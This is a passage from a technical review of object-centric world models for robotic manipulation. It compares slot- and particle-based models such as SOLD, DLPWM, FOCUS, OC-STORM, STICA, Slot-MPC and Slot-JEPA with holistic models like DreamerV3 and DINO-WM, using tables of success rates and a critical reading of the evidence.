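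A fixed number of slots limits how many objects the model can represent. In traffic videos with up to 20 cars, Daniel and Tamar had only enough computing power to give SlotFormer ten slots, and it missed some of the cars. Extra slots help with crowded scenes but can make the model slightly worse at dividing simple ones. QASA therefore adapts the number of slots to each image.

Errors appear around contact even when the scene is otherwise divided well. Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments at which a simulated arm touched an object. The object's position, size and appearance in the latent state began to change up to ten frames before contact, although nothing had moved it yet. They suspect that the approaching arm disturbs the object's particle, and that the policy then receives unreliable information just as it tries to grasp. Dividing the scene may therefore fail at the stage where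 it would help most, because a holistic model's errors also grow fastest there.

Cloth and liquids do not fit the scheme well. SAVi's main tests contained only rigid objects. A towel could occupy one slot, but a single vector would have to describe every fold, and the shared rule would have to cover bending as well as sliding. Water is one object in a jug, a stream while the robot pours it, and perhaps many drops afterwards. Several particles might represent a towel more naturally than a single slot, but the model would then no longer represent the towel as one object.

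LPWM needs videos with recurring scenes and little camera motion, but many robot arms have a camera on the wrist, so the whole image shifts whenever the arm moves.

### Whether large models learn objects anyway

A large holistic model might learn to distinguish objects without a built-in division of the scene. DINOSAUR provides indirect evidence. It forms slots by grouping features from a network trained without slots, so those features must already contain much of the information about which regions belong together. A transformer that predicts such features, as DINO-WM's does, could use that information directly.

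So far, making models larger has not been enough to solve the problem. In WorldOracle's tests, even the largest holistic models predicted the robot's arms better than the objects. Daniel and colleagues argue that building object structure into a model can achieve what making it larger does not. Their compact model matched larger video generators on the BAIR dataset's low-resolution recordings of a robot arm.

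In the LPWM paper's comparisons between models of equal size, LPWM's advantage over the patch model varies by dataset. On higher-resolution BAIR videos, the two were nearly tied, with Fréchet video distances of 163.9 for LPWM and 164.4 for the patch model (lower is better). On Bridge, a more varied set of robot recordings with language instructions, LPWM did much better, scoring 47.8 against 146.9. These experiments do not test how the patch model would perform with billions of parameters and much more video. Holistic models can already train on large, general video collections, but LPWM is not yet suited to them.

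## Policies trained in object-centric rollouts: the experiments

Object-centric models predicted most of the test videos somewhat better than holistic ones, but this helps a robot only if a policy trained in such a model also performs its task better. SOLD tests this in the most detail. It trains its policy much as DreamerV3 does, on imagined rollouts of 15 steps with λ = 0.95, but its latent state consists of slots.

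Mosbach and colleagues call SOLD the first object-centric agent to learn directly from images using imagined rollouts. That claim needs some qualification because *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic* (2023) had already described ROCA, which learns a policy using a graph-network world model over objects, and reported tests in 2D scenes and simulated robotics.

### SOLD's eight tasks

All eight tasks use a simulated arm at a table. In the reaching tasks, the gripper has to move to a coloured sphere. In the pushing and picking tasks, it has to move a block to a marked position, which may be above the table in the picking tasks. An attempt succeeds if the gripper or block is within 5 cm of its goal at the last step.

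In half of the tasks, the target is identified by its colour. The arm might have to reach the red sphere with up to four others present or, in a harder version, the reddest of several spheres. In the other half, the target is the odd one out among three to five objects, such as one blue block among green ones. No fixed colour identifies it, so the agent has to compare the objects. In a harder version, the arm has to reach the only sphere of its colour among five, such as one red sphere with two green and two blue ones.

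The agent receives a reward at every step. For pushing and picking it is

r = 0.9 exp(−20d₁) + 0.1 exp(−10d₂)

where d₁ is the distance in metres from the correct block to its goal and d₂ is the distance from the gripper to that block. Touching the correct block 30 cm from the goal earns about 0.10 per step, and touching it 5 cm from the goal earns 0.43. The agent therefore gets frequent hints about which block matters, which a reward only for success would not provide.

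Mosbach and colleagues compared SOLD with a DreamerV3 of the same size, 12 million parameters, and with TD-MPC2 at its default 5 million. A fourth agent kept SOLD's general design but replaced the slots with a single vector of 512 numbers from a convolutional autoencoder. The team enlarged this agent's other networks to compensate for the missing slots, bringing it to about 60 million parameters. They also pretrained SOLD's encoder on about a million frames of random movements, and the learning curves include these frames in SOLD's total. Each agent trained three times on each task. The table gives final success rates in per cent.

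| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | One vector instead of slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the named colour | 87.4 | 97.6 | 83.2 | 97.9 |
| Reach the reddest | 45.6 | 79.1 | 39.2 | 91.1 |
| Push the named block | 97.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| Pick the named block | 96.7 | 87.6 | 22.9 | 85.8 |
| **Average, named target** | 81.7 | 84.2 | 55.1 | 89.4 |
| Reach the odd one out | 14.6 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 91.8 |
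| Reach the colour that appears once | 13.9 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 69.6 |
| Push the odd one out | 70.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 80.6 |
| Pick the odd one out | 33.9 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 56.4 |
| **Average, odd one out** | 33.1 | 17.3 | 6.9 | 74.6 |

SOLD more than doubled the success rate of the next-best agent on the odd-one-out tasks. Its lead on the named-target tasks is less convincing because it beat DreamerV3 only at plain reaching and at reaching the reddest sphere. DreamerV3 finished 14 points ahead at pushing and 11 at picking. Mosbach and colleagues write that, over the course of training, SOLD outperformed both rivals on all but the easiest reaching task, but the final success rates do not support this for pushing or picking a named block.

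The picking result in the second group is also uncertain. Across three runs each, the standard deviation of the success rate was 25 points for SOLD and 36 for DreamerV3, so the 22-point difference between them could easily be chance. The evidence is strongest on the two odd-one-out reaching tasks, where SOLD beat DreamerV3 by 77 and 56 points with little variation between runs.

### Better prediction or a better input for the policy

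Slots may have helped SOLD by making its rollouts more faithful, its reward predictions more accurate, or its actor's input more useful for choosing actions than a single undivided vector.

SOLD's advantage was largest on the reaching tasks, where the arm only has to move to a sphere. The world model mostly has to predict the arm's own movement and keep each sphere's colour and position unchanged. On named-target pushing and picking, where the model has to predict contact, DreamerV3 did better. This suggests that predicting interactions between objects was not the main benefit. If three, four and five objects are equally common, an arm that reached for a random sphere would find the odd one out about 26% of the time. DreamerV3 succeeded less often than that, so it had apparently not learned to select the right sphere.

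A transformer over slots suits this selection because it can compare each object's colour with the others' directly. The reward head and critic benefit from the same comparison. If the reward head cannot identify the odd sphere, it gives imagined rollouts the wrong rewards even when the predicted movements are perfect. The comparison is also possible with a holistic latent, since DreamerV3 pushed the correct odd block in 70% of attempts, far more often than chance. The paper does not explain why DreamerV3 could do this but could not reach the odd sphere.

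Replacing SOLD's slots with a single vector does not show whether the slots help through the predictions or through the policy's input, since it changes both. The resulting agent is also a poor representative of holistic models. It has five times as many parameters as DreamerV3 but scored 6.9% on the odd-one-out tasks, compared with DreamerV3's 33.1%. A more informative experiment would decode DreamerV3's rollouts into images, extract slots from those images and train SOLD's actor on them. If the actor did as well as it does in SOLD, the benefit would come from the input rather than the predictions.

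The direct evidence about SOLD's predictions comes from image sequences that were judged by eye. The model predicted 50 frames from a single starting frame, without seeing any further images. In the published examples, the arm and blocks move accurately, each slot keeps representing the same object, and the goal marker reappears correctly after the arm has hidden it. This is encouraging because the sequences are more than three times as long as the rollouts used to train the policy. However, Mosbach and colleagues did not measure whether DreamerV3's predictions were any worse.

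In a pushing task, SOLD's actor attended most to the slots for the robot and the correct block and ignored the other blocks. It also attended to a slot for the goal marker from 15 steps earlier, the last time the marker was visible. Some of SOLD's advantage may therefore come from direct access to past slots, since DreamerV3's actor must rely on what its recurrent state has retained.

### What SOLD leaves unsolved

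When the team froze SOLD's encoder after training it on random movements, a green block dissolved in the model's images as the gripper lifted it. In another example, the model merged a blue block with the blue parts of the arm and drew a piece of arm between the gripper's fingers. Letting the encoder keep learning fixed both errors. The second error could also occur with other robots whose colour resembles that of the objects they handle.

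The world model is also deterministic, so it cannot represent both outcomes when a tall block might topple either way. Unlike PlaNet, SOLD learned without a stochastic state, perhaps because its tasks contain little such uncertainty.

Mosbach and colleagues also tested SOLD on four tasks that they had not designed around objects. It succeeded in every attempt at pressing a button and hammering a nail in Meta-World, a simulated manipulation benchmark. It scored 497 out of 1,000 on balancing a pole and 645 on spinning an object with a finger. The team gives no scores from other agents for these tasks, so the results show that slots can work outside the main test suite but not that they give an advantage there. SOLD has not run on a physical robot, and its developers expect that extending its encoder to complex real scenes will be difficult.

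### DLPWM reaches the block but fails to grasp it

Experiments with DLPWM, the particle model from Ferraro and colleagues, show that good image prediction is not enough for training a good policy. The team trained DLPWM and DreamerV3 on the same recordings of a simulated arm lifting a cube. They also built the Generalization Arena, where the object is a cube, a ring or an L-shaped piece in red, blue or green. They trained the models on seven of the nine combinations of shape and colour and held back the other two for testing.

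The table compares LPIPS, where lower is better, for reconstructing images and for predicting 15 steps ahead.

| Test | Reconstruction, DreamerV3 | Reconstruction, DLPWM | Prediction, DreamerV3 | Prediction, DLPWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube lifting | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Arena, familiar combinations | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Arena, new combinations | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

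DLPWM reconstructed images better than DreamerV3 in all three tests, but it lost most of this advantage in prediction. On new combinations, DLPWM's score worsened by 0.054 from reconstruction to prediction, while DreamerV3's worsened by 0.022. Better reconstruction did not slow the growth in error, contrary to what the argument for object latents would suggest.

The team then trained policies for cube lifting while both world models continued to learn. DLPWM's policies learned to reach the cube in the first 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it, and earned less reward than DreamerV3's. This happened whether a graph network or a transformer combined the particles, so the problem was probably not specific to one way of pooling them. The researchers ran only two seeds of each, too few to estimate the size of the gap.

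This task is a poor test of an object-centric model's strengths because there is only one cube, so the policy never has to choose between objects. SOLD also did worse than DreamerV3 at picking up a named block, but it still succeeded in 86% of attempts, so object latents do not prevent a policy from learning to grasp. The two systems differ in their encoders, rewards and pretraining, and it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

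### The 39 contacts

Ferraro and colleagues suspect that grasping failed because an object's latent state shifts up to ten frames before the arm touches it. They found this shift around 39 contacts in ten evaluation episodes. The policy could therefore receive the wrong position for the cube during the final approach, when a one-centimetre error may determine whether the gripper closes around it.

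A plausible explanation is that the approaching arm enters the small window the encoder crops around the cube's particle, which changes the window's contents even though the cube has not moved. The arm may also hide part of the cube. The contacts came from evaluation episodes, so the disturbance seems to begin when the encoder processes images, not only when the model predicts ahead.

The analysis does not show that the shift caused the failed grasps. DreamerV3's latent state describes the arm and the cube together, so it must also change as the arm approaches, yet DreamerV3's policy learned the task more successfully. Testing the explanation would require removing the shift, for example by giving the policy the cube's true position, and seeing whether grasping improved.

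Ferraro and colleagues propose adding a moving average of each object's latent state to the policy's input:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)zₜ

where z is the object's current latent state and β sets how slowly the average changes. The policy would also receive z itself, so that it could still react to sudden movements. With β = 0.9, a false shift of 1 cm that lasts one frame moves the average by only 1 mm. But if the shift lasts for ten frames, the average moves by 6.5 mm. The method would therefore suppress brief errors much better than the long ones that the contact analysis found. A larger β would smooth these too, at the cost of a slower response when the cube really moves. The researchers have not tested the proposal.

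The DLPWM paper also mentions that particles sometimes drift from one object to another. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) argues that keeping each slot on the same object over time matters more for a world model than dividing individual frames accurately. DLPWM's strong reconstructions would not reveal this drift, because an image can look correct whichever particle represents the cube.

Another way to deal with contact is to limit how far the policy relies on the model. *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model* (2026) introduces ObjMimic, a policy that makes an object follow a given path. Its world model predicts contact impulses and the object's motion from partial 3D point clouds, and the policy learns by backpropagating through short rollouts. Another component learns where the model's derivatives are reliable and leaves the remaining steps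 to the critic. ObjMimic collects its data in a conventional simulator, so it avoids much of the problem of discovering objects in images, which SOLD and DLPWM have to solve.

### FOCUS adds objects to an undivided state

An agent can learn about objects without predicting each one separately. *FOCUS* (Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the RSSM from DreamerV2, which predicts the whole scene in one state. A small network takes this state and an object's label and extracts a latent vector for that object. The decoder has to reconstruct the object's pixels and outline from this vector.

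The training loss therefore gives objects more weight, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of pixel reconstruction. FOCUS needs an outline of each object as a training target. Some simulators supply these outlines, and in the other experiments a pretrained segmentation network found the object from its name and a tracker followed it. But the imagined rollouts still predict the scene as a whole, so FOCUS does not test whether predicting objects separately makes rollouts more accurate.

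FOCUS mainly uses the object vectors for exploration. Its reward for exploring is higher when an object's vector is far from its nearest neighbours among the other vectors in a batch:

r ∝ Σᵢ log ‖s − sᵢ‖

where s is the object's vector and the sum covers its 30 nearest neighbours. Moving the arm in front of an empty table earns little, while turning or pushing the object into an unfamiliar position earns more. The critic and actor learn to seek this reward in imagined rollouts.

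In ten simulated manipulation tasks, agents exploring with FOCUS touched and moved objects more than agents using three other exploration methods. After 2 million steps of exploration, the researchers trained the agents on six tasks that gave a reward only on success, and the FOCUS agents made the most progress overall. FOCUS could get the arm to interact with the red block often enough to find the first reward, which DreamerV3's entropy bonus does not do.

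A separate experiment removed the need for such exploration by rewarding progress at every step. Across six tasks, including opening a drawer and stacking cubes, FOCUS had a higher mean and median score than Dreamer after 2 million steps. It also did better than a version of Dreamer that received the objects' positions. FOCUS's predictions around the objects were more accurate, while Dreamer's sometimes blurred a can or a banana. These results suggest that an undivided dynamics model can gain some of the benefits of object information, provided the loss makes the state represent the objects well.

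FOCUS also tests exploration on a physical Franka arm. A yellow brick was tied to the gripper with a string, and the arm could only push it within a flat area. After pretraining on 50,000 random interactions, or about 24 hours of robot time, the FOCUS agent explored for 10,000 more steps and touched the brick more often than the other agents. The gap was smaller than in simulation, and the robot had no task to complete. The method also needs much more computation with more than two objects, because each needs its own reconstruction and outline.

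### Evidence from games

The largest test of adding objects to an existing world model comes from games. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (first released as *Objects Matter*), Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) added object vectors to DreamerV3 and to STORM, a transformer-based world model. A person marks the important objects in a few frames, typically six to 12. A frozen segmentation network then tracks them and produces a vector for each. The world model predicts these vectors together with a latent for the whole image, and the policy trains on the resulting rollouts.

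The table gives scores on 26 Atari games with 100,000 samples of play per game, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The researchers ran each agent five times. SAM2 and Cutie are segmentation networks. "Objects found" means the 13 games in which the networks could reliably detect every important object.

| Agent | Mean (%) | Median (%) | Mean, objects found (%) | Mean, other games (%) |
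|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 106.6 | 33.2 | 144.0 | 69.2 |
| DreamerV3 with Cutie vectors | 119.4 | 42.6 | 160.8 | 78.0 |
| STORM | 114.2 | 42.5 | 147.7 | 80.8 |
| STORM with object outlines | 107.2 | 35.5 | 142.4 | 72.0 |
| STORM with SAM2 vectors | 124.6 | 35.0 | 175.9 | 73.3 |
| STORM with Cutie vectors | 134.8 | 43.8 | 186.2 | 83.4 |

Adding object vectors from Cutie, a segmentation network, raised the mean score of both world models. For STORM, almost all of the gain came from games where Cutie could detect the objects. Supplying only the objects' outlines did not help, probably because a 64-by-64-pixel outline loses detail and is hard to predict.

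Zhang and colleagues chose Cutie vectors for their final agent, OC-STORM, because that version scored highest on these games, so the reported gain is slightly optimistic. Two agents without object labels, DIAMOND and Δ-IRIS, reached higher means of 145.9% and 138.3%, but needed five to 15 times as much computing time. Object vectors can therefore improve a small world model in these games with relatively little computing time.

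OC-STORM mostly outperformed STORM in Hollow Knight, a game with much more detailed graphics. The win rate rose from 5% with STORM to 48% with OC-STORM against the opponent Mage Lord, and from 67% to 100% against Hornet Protector. Against God Tamer, it fell from 70% to 55%, although the agent's average reward increased. Some of the original STORM's reconstructions showed the background accurately but omitted the player and opponent, so adding object vectors restored information that the policy needed.

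The same team also tested OC-STORM on four simulated manipulation tasks from Meta-World, where it generally learned with fewer samples than STORM. This suggests that the benefit extends beyond games. But the segmentation networks may fail to separate identical objects, which is a serious problem for a robot arm facing several blue blocks. A person also has to decide in advance which objects matter, so OC-STORM receives help that SOLD does not.

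### Separating the world model from the policy's input

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) introduces STICA, which allows a more direct comparison of these two sources of improvement. STICA learns slots from images without labels or separate pretraining and represents the unchanging background with one additional learned state. A transformer predicts the slots, and the actor and critic use their own transformers to choose and evaluate actions.

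STICA's actor and critic also estimate how relevant each object is. A small network gives each slot a score between 0 and 1, and the attention that the actor or critic pays to the slot is multiplied by this score. Suppose an actor gives 40% of its attention to a red block, 40% to a blue one and 20% to its own token. With scores of 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, the products are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.20, which become 60%, 7% and 33% when rescaled to add up to 100%. Nishimoto and Matsubara call this "causality-aware", but they explain that the term refers to dependence between parts of the network, not causal inference.

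The STICA paper tests its method mainly on simulated navigation. In eight Safety Gym tasks, a small vehicle uses first-person images to drive to goals or press buttons among obstacles. STICA's average score was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3 and 8.4 for TWM, a transformer model that represents the scene as a whole. DreamerV3 did better on the simplest task, 19.1 to 13.6, and matched STICA on another.

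The second set of tasks, none of which required grasping, included two 2D games and a simulated robot finger that had to touch the correct object. STICA succeeded with the finger in 86.7% of attempts, compared with 77.2% for TWM and 69.7% for DreamerV3. When an agent had to push an object to a goal in one of the 2D games, STICA succeeded 33.3% of the time and DreamerV3 15.6%.

To see what each part contributed, the researchers built intermediate versions between TWM and STICA and trained them on two of the button-pressing tasks. Adding the object-centric world model while keeping the original actor and critic helped only marginally. Replacing the actor and critic with transformers over slots helped noticeably, and adding the relevance scores helped substantially. In these tasks, how the policy used the objects mattered more than having a model that predicted them.

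This fits SOLD's results but is not conclusive. The original actor and critic were not designed to take slots as input, so they may have been unable to use better predictions. The experiment also covers only two navigation tasks, which involve little of the contact that makes manipulation hard to predict.

### Object representations without imagined rollouts

Behaviour cloning can test the policy's input by itself, because the policy only copies demonstrations and never trains in a world model. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, trained the same kind of policy with three frozen image encoders. One, SAVi, produces slots. The other two, DINO and R3M, describe the whole image, and R3M was pretrained on videos of people using their hands. Each policy learned from 2,000 simulated demonstrations per task.

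When the arm had to push a red cube to a target, the R3M policy succeeded in 88% of trials and the SAVi policy in 69%. But when the other objects had unfamiliar colours, R3M's success fell to 26% and SAVi's only to 55%. Only the SAVi policy could pick up the cube and move it to the right place, which it did in 56% of trials. None of the three policies managed to put the cube in a bin. The SAVi policy carried the cube above the bin but did not let go, perhaps because the single camera made the cube appear to be inside already.

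Slots may not account for all of SAVi's advantage, since SAVi was trained on images from these tasks and the other encoders were not. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) controlled the comparison more closely by holding the policy fixed and comparing slots built on DINO features with a single DINO feature vector, without training either encoder further. On a simulated cube-picking task, slots raised success from 32.6% to 55.0%. A grid of patches with 16 times as many tokens did no better than the single vector, so the improvement did not come simply from giving the policy more tokens.

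Li and colleagues also classified the failures and found that adding spatial information reduced near misses, in which the arm was slightly out of position, but not failures in which the arm never grasped the cube. DLPWM's policies also had the most difficulty with grasping, although its particles record position explicitly. Information about roughly where an object is seems to solve only part of the problem.

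*STORM* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) extends the evidence to physical robots. It describes an image encoder, unrelated to the STORM world model, that groups features from a frozen DINOv2 network into slots and uses the nouns in the robot's instruction to guide which objects the slots represent. All the policies compared had the same architecture and learned from 50 demonstrations per task. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Changed" scenes had new distracting objects, lighting or textures.

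| Encoder | Meta-World, familiar / changed | LIBERO, familiar / changed | Real Franka arm, familiar / changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 73.8 / 39.6 | 78.9 / 70.3 | 22.0 / 0.1 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 71.8 / 43.8 | 77.5 / 65.3 | 40.2 / 12.4 |
| DINOSAUR, slots without language | 73.2 / 46.0 | 77.3 / 73.2 | 40.1 / 27.2 |
| STORM, slots guided by language | 74.8 / 52.3 | 89.6 / 83.1 | 55.2 / 41.9 |

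Slots without language made little difference in familiar simulated scenes, but they helped when the scenes changed. On the real robot, they matched fine-tuned DINOv2 features in familiar scenes and did better in changed ones. Guiding the slots with language improved every result. The robot made 15 attempts at each of the four real tasks, which included stacking bowls and putting a screwdriver in a drawer. Small differences on these tasks would mean little, but STORM's lead over the frozen features is large.

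These policies improved without any imagined rollouts, so SOLD's higher success rates do not by themselves show that its rollouts were more faithful than DreamerV3's. The imitation results also do not measure how much of SOLD's advantage came from its input, because none of the imitation tasks required the arm to find the odd one out.

The benefit also depended on how the slots were trained and what they contained. Training them from scratch on the robot demonstrations reduced success on Meta-World to 69.0% in familiar scenes and 32.5% in changed ones, both below the frozen features. When Chapin and colleagues removed the explicit position of each slot's mask, success in familiar scenes fell from 74.8% to 64.4%. Adding back only the mask's centre restored the full score and worked better than adding its bounding box. So even a policy with a separate vector for the red block benefits from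 receiving the block's position directly.

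## Planning with object latents: the experiments

SOLD uses predicted slots to train a policy. Slot-MPC, which Spieler and colleagues presented in May 2026, instead searches over predicted slots to control simulated robot arms. It starts each search from a policy that copies demonstrations, so its success rates don't come from the predictions alone.

### How Slot-MPC plans

For each task, the world model learned from 9,000 recordings of an arm moving at random, without rewards. SAVi learned to divide the images into four slots, and the action-conditioned OCVP learned to predict how they change. Separately, a policy learned by behaviour cloning from 200 demonstrations for the two easier tasks and 1,800 for the two harder ones. At run time, the planner repeats five steps:

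1. Encode the current image and an image of the finished task into slots.
2. Let the policy choose an action, predict the next slots, and continue for 8 or 15 steps.
3. Match the final predicted slots to the goal slots and add up the squared distances, J = Σₖ ‖ŝₖ − gₖ‖².
4. Improve the action sequence with three gradient steps, a ← a − 0.001 · ∂J/∂a.
5. Execute the first action and start again from the new image.

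The policy never receives the goal image, which affects the actions only through J.

Slot-MPC's latent state is 99.3% smaller than DINO-WM's, with 512 numbers (four slots of 128) instead of 75,264 (196 patches of 384). One round of planning took Slot-MPC 0.42 seconds on the two easier tasks, compared with 144 seconds for DINO-WM. The smaller state accounts for only part of this difference, since the two also search differently. When MPPI replaced gradient steps, planning over the same slots took 4.2 seconds.

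### Success rates and the starting policy

Spieler and colleagues ran 50 full episodes per task. The table gives success rates in per cent, with altered versions of Slot-MPC in the lower half.

| Method | Press a button | Pull a lever | Stack two blocks | Put a square nut on a peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| DreamerV3 | 64 | 56 | 30 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning with a goal image | 54 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
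| DINO-WM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slot-MPC's policy, no planning | 64 | 52 | 36 | 18 |
| One vector instead of slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Gradient search from actions of zero | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MPPI instead of gradient search | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Slot-MPC beat DreamerV3 by six episodes at stacking, which could be chance, but its lead on the nut task is clear. DreamerV3 also learned under different conditions, from rewards and 1 million to 5 million steps of online practice.

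Most of Slot-MPC's success comes from the starting policy. Planning added no successes on the first two tasks, three in 50 at stacking, and two on the nut task. The search can find useful actions without the policy. When it started from zeros, it pressed the button in 32% of episodes, but it never completed either of the harder tasks.

MPPI's result casts more doubt on the world model. Success at pressing the button fell from 64% to 4%, even though the search also started from the policy's suggestions. Spieler and colleagues suspect that MPPI's more varied action sequences take the model outside its training data, while three small gradient steps stay close to the policy. Random movements rarely stack blocks, so the model probably had few examples of the events it needed to predict. With only 64 samples in each of five rounds, MPPI may also have missed good sequences. Either way, the slots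 did not make the model accurate enough for a wide search.

Replacing the slots with one vector lowered stacking success from 42% to 20%, but it also changed the policy's input, as in the similar test of SOLD. Without planning, the slot policy still scored 36%, well above the single-vector version with planning, so much of the difference may come from the input. The paper does not report a test of the single-vector policy without planning.

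The study measured prediction quality with image scores, not object positions or contact outcomes. It does show one case in which DINO-WM predicted that the robot would press a button, but the simulated robot missed it on the right.

### DINO-WM's zero and its 91%

Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, found DINO-WM far more successful. They tested it on Push-T against their own slot model, C-JEPA. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a model that predicts the features of an observation instead of its pixels. All the models below build on DINOv2 features and plan with CEM:

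| Model | Numbers per frame | Success on Push-T (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, image patches | 75,264 | 91.3 |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 768 | 60.7 |
| Slots with a JEPA predictor | 768 | 76.0 |
| C-JEPA, which also hides slots in training | 768 | 88.7 |

The 768 numbers are four slots plus one vector for the action and one for proprioception, the robot's readings of its own position and speed. C-JEPA scored slightly lower than DINO-WM, with scores corresponding to 133 and 137 successes in 150 trials. Spieler and colleagues write that C-JEPA does not match DINO-WM, but the difference is too small to tell which is better. With the same search settings, C-JEPA planned more than eight times as fast, taking 673 seconds for 50 trials compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM.

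DINO-WM's scores of 91% and zero come from very different tests. In Push-T, the goal was only 25 steps away, and the models received proprioception. In the Slot-MPC tests, DINO-WM had to complete whole tasks with a 3D arm from images alone, after learning from random movements. Spieler and colleagues also tested it with goals 25 steps away, where it reached 56% of the button goals, 10% of the lever goals and none of the stacking goals. At 50 steps, it reached 28% of the button goals and none of the others. Distance to the goal explains part of the disagreement, and the harder tasks and poorer data probably explain much of the rest. Neither score shows that slots predict better than patches. With the same predictor, replacing patches with slots lowered the Push-T score by 31 percentage points.

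### Whether hiding slots teaches interactions

C-JEPA's extra training hides the recent history of some slots, leaving only their first state, and the model has to reconstruct the hidden states from the other slots. If the T-shaped block's history is hidden, for example, the model has to infer the block's movement from the pusher's. Nam and colleagues expected this to teach the model how objects affect one another.

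Their best evidence comes from questions about videos of colliding shapes, such as what would have happened without one of the objects. A separate network answers the questions using the model's predicted trajectories. Hiding up to four slots raised accuracy on these counterfactual questions from 48% to 69%. With slots from SAVi, hiding two raised it from 41% to 60%, but hiding four lowered it to 34%. Such questions test the content of the rollouts more directly than planning success does, though the answering network trains on the same model's rollouts and may learn to compensate for their errors.

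The benefit for planning is less certain. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* repeated the Push-T experiment with the same encoder, VideoSAUR, and with SlotContrast, which separates the objects more cleanly and keeps each one in the same slot over time. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Encoder | Proprioception | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
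| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |

Hiding slots helped only when the slots were poor and the model received the robot's proprioceptive readings. Those readings reveal where the pusher is even when its slot is hidden, so the model may have used them as a shortcut instead of learning how objects interact. With SlotContrast, the planner did as well without hidden slots or proprioception as with them.

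The same study saved SlotContrast at several stages of training and built a world model on each version. Planning success rose with how well the slots separated the objects (correlation 0.96) until both levelled off. Other properties of the encoder may also have improved during training, so the correlation does not prove that better separation caused the higher success rate. In a second task, moving a cube with a simulated arm, the relationship levelled off early. The large arm dominates the measure of slot quality, and random actions succeed 48% of the time because only the cube's final position counts.

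SlotContrast's planner performed best when objects changed colour in Push-T, and DINO-WM performed almost as well. Every model failed when an object changed shape, because a new shape responds differently to contact. Like the Push-T test by Nam and colleagues, these experiments measured task success, not the error in predicted object positions.

### What a distance between slots can miss

On the button and lever tasks, Slot-MPC often brought the arm close to its goal, but the arm did not press the button all the way down, or the gripper slipped off the lever. Such failures can be hard for the planner to distinguish from success, because the few millimetres of movement that separate them barely change the slots.

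Suppose each slot contained only a position in centimetres. One plan presses the button fully but leaves the arm 3 cm from its position in the goal image, for a squared error of 3² = 9. Another puts the arm exactly in place but leaves the button 1 cm too high, for a squared error of 1. The planner picks the second plan, which fails. The goal image shows where everything should be, but not which differences matter for the task.

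The slope of the squared distance also shrinks as the arm approaches. It is twice the remaining distance, so it is 25 times smaller at 2 mm than at 5 cm. With only three gradient steps and a fixed step size, the last correction may be too small to finish the press. Force is also a problem because a gripper resting on a button can look the same in an image as one pushing against it.

Comparing the slots' masks, which show the pixels each slot covers, lowered success from 42% to 30% at stacking and from 22% to 10% on the nut task. Spieler and colleagues explain that large objects and the background dominate such a comparison. They suggest adding proprioception or intermediate goals to fix the unfinished presses.

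Push-T is a poor test of this weakness because it allows errors of 20 units in a workspace 450 units wide and 20 degrees in the block's angle. A robot fitting a part onto a peg would fail with errors that large.

### Slot-JEPA: fixed slots and moving masks

A distance between masks can also fail when the object is far from its goal. Suppose the red block is in cell 2 of a row of ten. Whether its goal is cell 5 or cell 8, the two masks differ in exactly two cells, so moving closer does not lower the cost until the masks overlap. *Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses optimal transport, which measures how far one mask has to move to become the other. With squared distances, the cost is 9 for cell 5 and 36 for cell 8. The paper's "unbalanced" version also lets a mask grow or shrink, with a penalty, because an object may be partly hidden.

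Slot-JEPA extracts 16 slots from a few reference images and then keeps them fixed. Each frame has a mask for every slot, and the features of patch n are approximately

zₙ ≈ Σₖ mₖₙ sₖ

where sₖ is the fixed content of slot k and mₖₙ is its share of the patch. The world model predicts only the masks, so the content of the red block's slot cannot turn blue during a rollout. A wrong mask can still put that content in the blue block's place. Because every frame uses the same slots in the same order, the planner does not need to match them to the goal.

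The masks are compact enough for the program to store many past transitions. The model predicts the next transition using five of these, chosen mostly for their similarity to the current situation.

Wen and colleagues tested the planner on 50 cases in each of six flat environments. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the last three columns, the wall layouts or object shapes did not appear in training. LeWM encodes the whole image in one vector.

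| Model | Two rooms | Maze | Push-T | Two rooms, new layouts | Maze, new layouts | Pushing new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 50 | 100 | 74 | 82 | 86 | 28 |
| LeWM | 80 | 98 | 88 | 52 | 88 | 30 |
| Slot-JEPA, ordinary predictor without the memory | 100 | 100 | 76 | 94 | 98 | 40 |
| Slot-JEPA, no transport cost when planning | 96 | 92 | 82 | 78 | 90 | 50 |
| Slot-JEPA | 100 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 96 | 58 |

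The stored transitions made no real difference in the rooms and mazes, but they helped with pushing. Without them, Slot-JEPA did about as well as DINO-WM on Push-T. The full model beat LeWM there by only two cases. With new shapes, the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder reached 54% when the planner also received the goal's true coordinates, also within two cases of Slot-JEPA.

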